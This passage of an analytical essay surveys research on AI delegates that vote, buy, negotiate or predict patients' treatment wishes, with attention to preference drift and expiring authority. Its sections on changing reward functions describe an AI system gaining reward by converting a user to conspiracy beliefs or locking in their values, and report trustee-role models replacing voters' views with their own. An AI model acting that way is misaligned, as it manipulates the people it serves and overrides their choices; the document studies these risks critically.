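| Films, books and podcasts: how unusual | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts: spread across categories | +0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Films, books and podcasts: psychological variety | +0.29 | −0.18 |

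Generic agents favoured popular items. Personalized agents kept people more distinct, but concentrated each person's choices within their existing profile. Variety fell further when agents chose one item at a time, as many delegates would, and when they worked from the person's past choices of the same kind of item. Agents given those past choices were also better at reflecting which people had unusual or varied tastes, so a builder may have to trade some variety for a more accurate picture of how people's tastes differ.

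Matz and colleagues measured what the agents chose, and did not follow people to see whether narrower choices narrowed their tastes.

### When the goal itself can change

Methods for aligning AI systems usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the function change. They write θ_t for the person's state of mind at step t, including their preferences and beliefs, and R_θ for the scores someone in that state would give. Each action by the AI system can alter both the world and the person's next state of mind. A designer then has to decide whose scores to add up:

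initial reward = Σ R_θ0(step t)

real-time reward = Σ R_θt(step t)

Real-time reward scores each step by the values the person has at that step. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each later one scores +100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead scores highest by getting him to believe them.

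Under initial reward, the system ignores any later change in Bob's values, so it no longer gains by converting him. But if Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his values, it does best by keeping him a believer, and by converting him back if he ever stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A delegate with a fixed cutoff is in much the same position, because it scores everything by the values in its record. Retraining may not help, since someone whose values the system has locked in may express the same values again.

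They compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each:

| Values that score the outcome | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The values they end up with | Ignores every objection from their earlier selves |
| The values they started with | Can lock those values in |
| The values they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them further, and can still reward influence |
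| Their values at each step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Their current values, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set they could come to hold, all of which must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

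The dilemma comes from scoring influence by values that the influence can change. If the system counts the new values, it can raise its score by creating them. If every possible self has a veto, some self will usually block even helpful influence. For example, Tom's old self might veto an article about malaria that his later self would be grateful for.

The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a sense of how large such a failure could be. In a simulation, a recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences users had while using it, but −0.08 by the preferences they started with. With a penalty for shifting preferences, it scored 5.28 and 6.21, respectively.

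### The lock-in hypothesis

The loop could also affect a whole population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from the people they have influenced, until some beliefs become very hard to change. People treat the model's view as independent support for their own, even though the model partly learned that view from them.

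In their mathematical version, many people and one AI system try to estimate the same quantity. The system gives each person's view a weight λ₁, and each person gives the system's view a weight λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. The group ends up confident in a false answer if:

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. For one person with a personal model, λ₁ × λ₂ alone must exceed 1. That could happen if the model gives full weight to what the person says and the person trusts the model's account of them more than their own judgment. The result assumes that there is a true answer, and there may not be one for values.

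Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that, unknown to them, drew its views from theirs. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics tested. The evidence from real users is weaker. In about 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages narrowed over time for GPT-4 but widened for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5's trend turned downward at each of three switches to a new model version. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity declined after such switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers don't know what caused the drops, and these chatbots were not personal models. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization would only shrink the echo chamber to one person.

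### Influence from everyone else

Friends, employers and advertisers all affect what someone comes to want, so a delegate isn't objectionable merely because it does too. Some of its influence may be welcome. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reported a field experiment in which recommendations changed what people chose partly by giving them information. The evidence on whether recommendations narrow people's choices is mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study of shopping sites in which recommendations reinforced existing preferences, and a field experiment in which they led customers to consider a wider range of products.

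A delegate could also free up time for reflection. Someone who no longer spends Sunday evening ordering groceries and comparing insurance policies might spend that time thinking about what they want from the next ten years. This is plausible for chores, which rarely lead anyone to rethink their values, but less so for decisions like Tom's, where making the choice is what prompts the reflection.

A delegate built from an old record keeps presenting the person with their own past preferences, whereas friends bring their own views, and some will notice and encourage a change. If the person agrees with those past preferences again, the delegate's builder may count that as proof that it works.

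Leaving a random tenth of the decisions to Tom would address part of the problem. He would regularly have a chance to reconsider, and his record would include some choices of his own. But he would still make those choices after spending the rest of the year reading about rescued dogs, so the builder would also need to compare him with people who had no delegate.

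## Delegates that vote, buy and negotiate

Tom's delegate only gives to charity, but researchers and companies have proposed delegates that would vote, argue, shop and manage a household's energy. Most of these proposals let the principal correct the delegate or switch it off, but none sets a date when the delegate's authority expires.

### Votes from a digital twin

Because few people have time to study hundreds of bills, César Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy* proposes giving each citizen a digital twin that predicts how they would vote on every bill before parliament. The twin would use survey answers, the user's corrections and, with permission, their reading, shopping and social media habits. Users could withdraw their data at any time and choose which algorithm makes the predictions. Hidalgo wants to begin with unofficial experiments whose votes don't count. He leaves open how often to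 ask users for input and whether their stated preferences should have "an expiration date".

Corrections would keep the record up to date only for bills the user looks at, but the system is meant to cover the bills they don't. In a Swiss proposal that Swissinfo describes, twins would vote in the first of two rounds of a referendum. The public could then debate the result, which would not be binding, so a wrong prediction could influence the debate without deciding the outcome.

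*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports a test of part of the idea in Brazil. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule that assumes people always side with the candidate who shares their ideology.

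However, the models received only facts such as age, education and political leaning about each person, and none of that person's own choices. The test therefore measured how well demographics predict policy preferences, not how well a model trained on a person's own choices would predict them. The models were also more accurate for liberal and college-educated volunteers, and some often changed their answer when the order of the two policies changed. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* includes the study, judges that language models are not ready for a full system of this kind.

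### Speaking for someone in a group

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write people's critiques for them in a group discussion. Three to five people in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. An AI mediator drafted a statement they might all accept, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. To write a person's critique, the model worked mainly from the opinion that person had just written.

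On their definition, a good representative doesn't have to use the person's own words, as long as the group's decision is worth as much to the participants:

representation error = difference between the value of the outcome with the person and with the model in their place

The full definition takes the largest error across a range of decision procedures, because a model can do well under one and badly under another. For example, if 70 of 100 people favour a plan and the majority decides, one delegate voting the wrong way doesn't change the result, but the same mistake could decide it when a plan needs everyone's consent.

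In the experiment, fine-tuned models replaced one person's critique, or everyone's, with little or no loss in estimated agreement with the final statement. But another model, rather than the participants, estimated that agreement, and the researchers tested only one mediator. By a second measure, it hardly mattered which model replaced a single person, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. A test like this could easily miss a delegate that misrepresents someone with unusual views. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulating discussions and warn against using them as substitutes for human accountability.

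Some people already use delegates in this way. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for absent users. An agent interviews its user, keeps a text file of their views, and joins new discussions on a schedule the user sets. It writes an opinion and ranks the statements other agents propose, and the site calculates a winner from the rankings. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result.

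Users are absent when their agents contribute, so a weekly email shows each user one recent action to review. A language model compares the agent's actions with its file on the user and chooses the one most likely to misrepresent them. This can catch an agent that departs from the file, but it can't detect that the file is out of date. If a user changes their mind in March and the file isn't updated, an opinion the agent gives in June will look safe if it matches the file.

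The file may also influence an agent's opinions less than it seems to. Opinions that agents wrote from their files alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but agents seem to fall back on the language model's default views when the file doesn't cover the topic.

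People seem to accept such agents as a second choice. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget. They preferred joining the discussion themselves to being represented by an agent, and preferred an agent to a single AI system that took their input and decided alone. They also changed their views more when they joined the discussion, so people who send a delegate may miss arguments that would have changed their minds.

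### Buying and negotiating

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose a personal agent that works continuously for its user and learns from instructions, behaviour and feedback. The user could let it manage some parts of life and only audit it afterwards, keep close control of others, and revoke its authority at any time. Two people's agents might arrange a meeting by exchanging acceptable times, and check with their users if no time suited both. An agent handling investments would pause a purchase that exceeded its user's risk limit, even if the user had asked for it.

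Products from 2026 keep the user more involved. According to Wu and colleagues, Meta's Muse asks permission before it sends messages or makes purchases, and xAI's Grok Bot checks with the user when it needs approval. OpenAI's dots work between conversations but return to the user with decisions that need human judgement. The company Cue envisions agents that have their own email, phone and wallet and act within limits the user sets.

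Wu and colleagues would score agents with an index that penalises supervision:

score = value delivered − λ × burden on the user

Value is net of running costs and lies between −1 and 1, and λ is the weight on the user's time and effort. If λ is 0.5 and a yearly interview about the user's values adds 0.1 to the burden, the added burden takes 0.05 off the score, and the score falls unless the interview raises the value delivered by at least that much. If users haven't noticed that an agent is following their old priorities, its value will seem unchanged, and an agent that never interviews them will outscore one that does.

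### Trusting an agent because you helped make it

Even users who examine their agent closely may miss such errors. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the United Kingdom help design agents to represent them on household energy. Such agents could choose tariffs, run appliances and coordinate local energy equipment, but the ones in this study only answered questions.

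A language model first turned each person's survey answers into a description of them. In an interview, participants corrected the description and compared their own answers on three scenarios with their agent's. When the answers differed substantially, the researcher updated the description and ran the test again. Participants and their agents later answered a new set of scenarios separately.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. On the new scenarios, though, agreement between participants and their agents ranged from full to almost none. Agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did. One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while agents cited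 the benefits to the power grid.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had watched the agent improve on a few scenarios, had put work into it, and may have mistaken general statements for personal ones. They hadn't seen how it performed on the new scenarios or how similar everyone's agents were. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their view to match, much as Tom moved toward his delegate's figure.

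The study had 12 participants and an unfamiliar subject, so some of the disagreement could be noise in the participants' own answers. One participant opposed cheaper tariffs for struggling households in the interview, and the description recorded that view. By the later survey the participant was neutral, but the agent, following the description, still objected.

At first, every participant wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with permission. But the agent appealed to them partly because they found energy decisions a chore, so they might soon approve its suggestions without reading them.

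### Past choices or written instructions

A principal can tell a delegate their preferences or let it learn them from past choices. Direct statements are often highly informative but scarce, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, so builders often infer preferences from behaviour.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two. They asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs, and the agents tried to predict those choices. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and real money depended on the results.

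| Basis for the prediction | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Past choices did slightly better than people's written instructions, and two well-chosen examples were enough to match the instructions. The main reason seems to be that people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Instructions written by an AI were more than six times as long and worked about as well as the choices, so text can convey those preferences.

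The advantage of choices was largest for people who violated the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The theory rules this out because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. People who choose this way may have preferences that are harder to describe.

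Instructions still worked better for 28% of participants. Among those for whom the choice of agent made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The whole experiment took about 27 minutes, so preferences had no time to drift. To see what drift would do, suppose that a share d of the person's answers to such questions has changed since they made the recorded choices, regardless of whether the agent would have predicted them correctly. The agent is now right if it was right before and the answer is the same, or if it was wrong before and the answer has flipped:

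accuracy with old choices = 0.74 × (1 − d) + 0.26 × d = 0.74 − 0.48d

This accuracy falls to 0.71 when d is 0.03 ÷ 0.48, or about 6%. So once one answer in 16 has changed, instructions written today would be as accurate as the old choices. Instructions also go out of date, with an accuracy of 0.71 − 0.42d, so choices would remain slightly more accurate than instructions of the same age until half the answers had changed. How recent the information is can therefore matter more than whether it comes from choices or instructions.

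Instructions do have one advantage over past choices when a person's circumstances change. The person can write "I've retired and can't afford to lose money" before making any choice that reflects it. The delegate then has to put the new statement ahead of the old choices, which it may not do reliably. When instructions and choices pointed to different answers, agents given both followed the instructions 67% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and 49% with GPT-5.4. A builder should therefore date both kinds of evidence and tell the model how to weigh them.

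### Stated views or long-term interests

In political theory, a representative acting as a delegate votes as constituents would, while one acting as a trustee votes for what seems best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement. A personal model with authority to act could take either role.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both on 100 invented American voters. For the delegate role, language models predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. For the trustee role, the models estimated how good a yes or a no would be for the voter in the short and long term. One version combined the two as:

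value of a vote = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value

Suppose a model scores a yes vote at 40 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 60 and 50. The trustee votes no if α, the weight on the short term, is above 0.5 and yes if it is below. The voter's interests depend on α and on scores that the model supplies.

The researchers also asked each model for its own default position, with no voter in mind. The table shows how often votes matched that default when the trustee put most weight on the long term:

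| Issues | Voters | Delegate role | Trustee role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | All, Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Contested | All, GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Contested | Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Contested | Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Contested | Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Contested | Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |
| Expert consensus | Republicans | 68% | 87% |
| Expert consensus | Income under $50,000 | 79% | 88% |

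On contested issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, the trustee role moved votes toward the model's own politics, especially for Republicans and people on low incomes. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The trustee role generally moved votes toward the expert consensus on issues that had one, such as vaccination and carbon emissions.

That second result is weaker than it looks. The models' defaults matched the experts on every consensus issue, so the same pull toward the default could explain both results, even if the models were no better at judging what is good for the voter. The voters were also invented, so they could not say whether the trustee had served them well.

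These results suggest that the trustee role would often replace the principal's outdated views with the language model's own. This limits its use as a remedy for drift, even though a model with a 30-year horizon isn't tied to old answers.

### Authority that runs out

In common-law countries, someone who authorizes an agent to act for them (the principal) can normally revoke that authority at any time, and it normally ends if the principal dies or loses mental capacity. A durable power of attorney keeps the authority in force after the principal loses capacity, though it still ends at death. These rules don't directly cover personal models, because the law generally treats software as a tool, not an agent.

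The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted, requires agents to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as they know them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The delegate role therefore comes first, and the trustee role is the fallback. Some acts, such as changing who receives the principal's life insurance, need explicit permission in the document. An agent's authority doesn't lapse with time unless the document says so. That is reasonable for a daughter who sees her father every week and notices how he has changed, but a delegate working from a fixed record wouldn't notice those changes.

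A delegate therefore needs an expiry date, and the date should depend on the decision. Let p be the chance that the principal would now reject the delegate's choice, L the loss if they would, and c the cost of asking them. The delegate should ask when:

p × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that asking takes a dollar's worth of the principal's time, and that p, the chance of a mistake, starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point a year. If a mistake costs $10, the delegate can act alone for eight years. At $20, its authority should expire after three years, and above $50 it should ask from the first day. Some losses, such as a vote against the principal's convictions, have no dollar value, so the principal would have to list by hand the decisions that risk them.

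Expiry also helps when the principal dies or becomes incapacitated, which software might not detect. If a delegate's authority lapses unless the principal renews it, the delegate will eventually stop buying groceries for someone who has died. Renewal should require the principal to answer some new questions rather than just approve the delegate, since Fell's participants happily endorsed agents that often disagreed with them.

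When someone revokes a delegate's authority, the people it deals with need to know. In ordinary agency law, a seller who reasonably believes that an agent still has authority can often hold the principal to the deal. To avoid this, a delegate's authority could be recorded in a register that sellers check before accepting an offer, and revoking it could cancel any pending orders. Habermolt can recalculate a result after a user withdraws an opinion, but a voter can't withdraw a secret ballot after the count.

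A delegate should therefore refer a decision back to the person when nobody can undo it, when the record doesn't cover the subject, as with car charging for Fell's agents, or when a recent statement contradicts older choices. It should never extend its own expiry date or shorten the list of decisions it has to refer back.

If a delegate's authority expires automatically, a principal who loses capacity can't renew it and would lose the delegate just when they most needed someone to act for them, for example in medical decisions. A durable power of attorney avoids that gap by naming a person, and it could also name someone to take over when the delegate's authority lapses.

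## Patients who can no longer be asked

A principal who has lost mental capacity can't renew, correct or overrule a delegate, and in medicine a mistake may be fatal. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops. Doctors save her life, but lack of oxygen has injured her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

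When patients can't decide about their own treatment, a surrogate, most often a relative, usually decides for them. In many countries the surrogate has to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. An advance directive, in which people record their treatment wishes while they still have capacity, can help. But most people never write one, and a directive may not cover the situation that arises.

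A personal model could do some of this work, but the patient's own record ends when they lose capacity, if not before, and nobody can check the model's answer with them. If doctors stop the feeding and S dies, she can't tell them they were wrong. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that even a patient who recovers may not be able to show whether the model was right, because the illness may have changed what they want.

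### How often relatives get it right

Researchers test surrogates on hypothetical cases. A person who still has capacity says whether they would want, for example, a ventilator after a severe stroke, and their surrogate separately predicts the answer. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe their review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

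In one review, surrogates were right about what patients wanted 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that, in this review, surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes didn't significantly help. Some smaller studies are more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values with a researcher.

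Earp and colleagues call surrogates' accuracy only slightly better than chance. Surrogates seem to do much better than a coin toss, but they may do no better than someone who always guesses the most common answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs, surrogates were right 96% of the time when predicting whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so always answering yes would have been more accurate.

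The study therefore also reports kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Surrogates also answered yes 97.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. On a question about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

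### How long treatment wishes last

A surrogate can remember a patient's words exactly and still be wrong if the patient has since changed their mind. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that followed people's wishes over time. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, the review found that most patients' wishes stayed stable, even when their health changed, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably.

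In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of these studies, at least half the patients changed their wishes at least once. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart.

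However, if researchers count everyone who ever gives a different answer, they will find more change the more often they ask. Suppose a patient's view never changes, but each time they answer there is a 10% chance that they say the opposite. The probability that k answers are not all the same is:

1 − 0.9^k − 0.1^k

This gives 18% for two answers, 34% for four and 52% for seven, which is the largest number of answers any of the studies collected. The percentage rises by an average of about seven points per extra interview, as Murali and colleagues also found among the 15 better studies. Length of follow-up made no measurable difference, although lasting drift should produce more change over longer periods.

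Noise of that size can't explain everything, because in three of the ten studies patients answered only twice. In two of those, patients received help planning their care between the two answers, which may have led some to reconsider.

Murali and colleagues found no study in which age or gender predicted whose preferences would change. Health, mood and understanding of the illness were better predictors. In single studies, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and those who felt hopeless were more likely to start valuing quality of life over length. Patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move toward wanting aggressive treatment. Their values may have stayed the same, with the change coming from a mistaken belief about what treatment could achieve. A surrogate or a model would need to know this before relying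 on their latest answer.

Some aims are also steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The share who rated extending life as important fell from 43% to 32% after 12 weeks, then rose to 39%. Only 61% of participants gave extending life a stable rating, compared with 86% for being comfortable. A model whose training data ends soon after an illness could therefore reproduce a temporary view of life-extending treatment as if it were lasting.

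### A model built from the patient's own words

The idea of predicting patients' wishes by computer predates current language models. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey the public about hypothetical treatments, then use the answers of similar people to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics objected that a patient's age or religion isn't the same as the patient's own reasons.

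Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on one patient's record. The record could include emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions and transcripts of conversations with doctors. The builder would collect it with the patient's permission or, failing that, the surrogate's. Patients could add to it while they still had capacity, by answering questions about hypothetical treatments or choosing between options that trade one benefit against another. Relatives could also describe what they thought the patient would want.

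The builder would then fine-tune the model on this material, with more training passes over the medical parts so that they counted for more than data like a shopping history. Once the patient had lost capacity, the surrogate and doctors could ask the model about the decision they faced. It would predict which treatment the patient would prefer, how the patient would want the decision made, and how certain and how strong those preferences were. The surrogate would treat the prediction as one piece of evidence.

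Earp and colleagues expect a P4 to be more accurate than a population-based predictor, particularly for people whose wishes are unusual for their background. They also think it could handle situations that no survey has covered, and that using it would better respect patients' autonomy because its predictions would be based on their own words. Present evidence casts doubt on the first advantage, since the models that Jia and colleagues tested on Dutch survey answers did worst on people with uncommon answers.

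### Objections to the proposal

Some critics argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires whoever decides to appreciate the patient's reasons as well as reach the right answer, and that a machine can't appreciate reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody asks this of relatives. If a daughter knows from a recent conversation that her father would refuse a ventilator, doctors will take her word even if she doesn't know his reasons.

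They add that a model could cite its evidence, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. The family could then judge how much the email mattered. This is a good safeguard, provided someone checks that the email exists, because language models can produce convincing reasons for almost any answer.

A patient might also object to having their wishes inferred from their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would make the P4 voluntary and let people exclude any source. They would otherwise leave the surrogate in charge. But in a survey they cite, only 21.8% of patients still prioritized involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

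Other critics doubt that everyday writing is good evidence of medical wishes, because people curate what they post and fear of being judged affects what they say in public. Earp and colleagues reply that people may also present themselves favourably when they plan their care, for example by playing up family values. They suggest using interviews and questionnaires alongside posts or instead of them.

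In the interviews that Park and colleagues collected, participants almost never stated a moral attitude outright, which supports the critics. Years of work emails would probably reveal even less about whether a patient would want a ventilator.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if the record contains relevant evidence, the family could presumably read it themselves, and if it doesn't, the model has little to go on. This leaves out indirect evidence, which a model might combine better than a grieving relative could. But when Park and colleagues' models had to rely on indirect evidence from the interviews, they did only slightly better than models given demographics.

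If a P4 needs patients to answer questionnaires, they might as well write an advance directive, but Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write one. They also mention other researchers' proposal that a P4 draft a directive for the person to correct while they still can. This seems the most promising use of the technology, because it gives the patient a chance to catch the model's mistakes.

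One objection is that a model built on old data misses later changes in the patient, such as a religious conversion. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives rely on old memories too, and that a P4 could include messages from the patient's last weeks of capacity, while an advance directive may be many years old. Patients could also ask the builder to leave out posts that no longer reflect their views.

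This helps only with changes that happened before the patient lost capacity and that show up in the record. If the builder trained the model on twenty years of email without giving recent messages extra weight, those messages could also have little influence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that a model may be able to predict a patient's preferences about a future illness but not their preferences once they have it.

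### First tests

The largest test so far used conventional machine learning, not a language model. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used demographics, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used more detail about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6%. How good that is depends on how many participants wanted CPR, because if 65% did, always predicting yes would have been nearly as accurate.

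Tests of language models have produced mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of how 50 synthetic patients, based on real patients' answers, chose between cancer treatments. GPT-4 predicted about 70% of new choices correctly with 28 examples per patient, but only 53% with five.

Examples helped even less in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tested predictions of individuals' choices about who should receive an organ. The paper reports that language models improved little or not at all when given 20 of a person's own choices, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 reached 82%. A builder who can collect structured choices may therefore do better with a simple model than with a language model.

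In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested an agent based on GPT-4o with 15 people aged 40 or over. In five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to having weeks to live, each participant said whether they would want CPR, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning and said whether they agreed. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, an NUS Medicine page about a project in Singapore, cites that figure for an early prototype.

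But in nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. It had correctly predicted only 56 of the 75 choices, or 75%. Giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, although nobody could have known those answers in advance. In the nine cases, participants may have learned something from the agent's reasoning or simply been persuaded by it. An unconscious patient can't respond to the agent's reasoning at all, so 75% better indicates how well such an agent would perform as a surrogate.

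Earp and colleagues also overstate the likely accuracy of interviews when they suggest they might produce "85% accuracy", much better than most surrogates. The number comes from the first version of the study by Park and colleagues, where it is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers. The 68% for surrogates is the share of all predictions that were correct, without that adjustment.

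A better test would follow people at high risk of losing capacity. Earp and colleagues propose building a model from older data, comparing its predictions with what patients say shortly before they lose capacity, and asking them again if they recover. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose a patient always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should recommend the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values rather than repeat the refusal. A model that did this would score worse on any test that compared its recommendations with the patient's stated choices.

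### Margo

Better predictions would not resolve every case. *Losing persons* recounts that early in his medical training, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a 55-year-old woman with advanced dementia. He called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known".

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while fully competent, had signed a document directing that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, doctors should not treat any other serious illness she caught. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* describes this version of the case, in which the document might even ask doctors to kill her. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

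Dworkin thought the earlier wishes should prevail. The first of his three main premises is that Margo is still the person who signed the document. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin acknowledges that some philosophers disagree, because they think a person survives only as long as enough of their memory and personality does.

The second, explained in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, is that people have two kinds of interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal. Critical interests concern whether a life goes well by the person's own standards, and Dworkin gives these more weight. The third is that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Margo can no longer do that, so her earlier decision is the one to respect.

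The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser starts from the patient as she is now. Someone with severe dementia may no longer care about the dignity or privacy that once mattered to her, so ignoring the directive may take away nothing she values, while following it would deprive her of a life she enjoys. Dresser also argues, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, that people writing directives may not foresee how they would experience dementia. This is one form of the difficulty people have predicting their own feelings.

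In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser adds that society's duties to people with disabilities also support limits on what directives can demand.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question in substituted judgment, what the patient would have decided, from the moral claim that doctors should follow that decision. A model can only help with the factual question. The table applies this distinction to Margo, assuming a model built from what she wrote before her dementia.

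| Claim | Could the model help to settle it? |
|---|---|
| Margo is still the person who signed | No, because this depends on what makes someone the same person |
| The directive expressed a lasting conviction | Yes, if she wrote about the subject over many years |
| She would have signed even if she had known she would be content | Partly, but nobody could check the answer |
| Critical interests outweigh experiential ones | No, though it could show whether she thought so |
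| She enjoys her life now | No, the people caring for her have to observe this |
| People misjudge what life with dementia is like | No, this takes studies of people who have it |
| Doctors should put her present interests first | No, this is a moral claim |

Families would most want a model for the third claim. Suppose it predicts, with 90% confidence, that Margo would have signed the directive even if she had known how content she would be. Dworkin could treat this as support for following the directive. It would settle much less for Dresser, because the prediction describes what the earlier Margo wanted, and the decision about antibiotics affects the present Margo. The prediction would also be based on a record that Margo wrote entirely before she had dementia.

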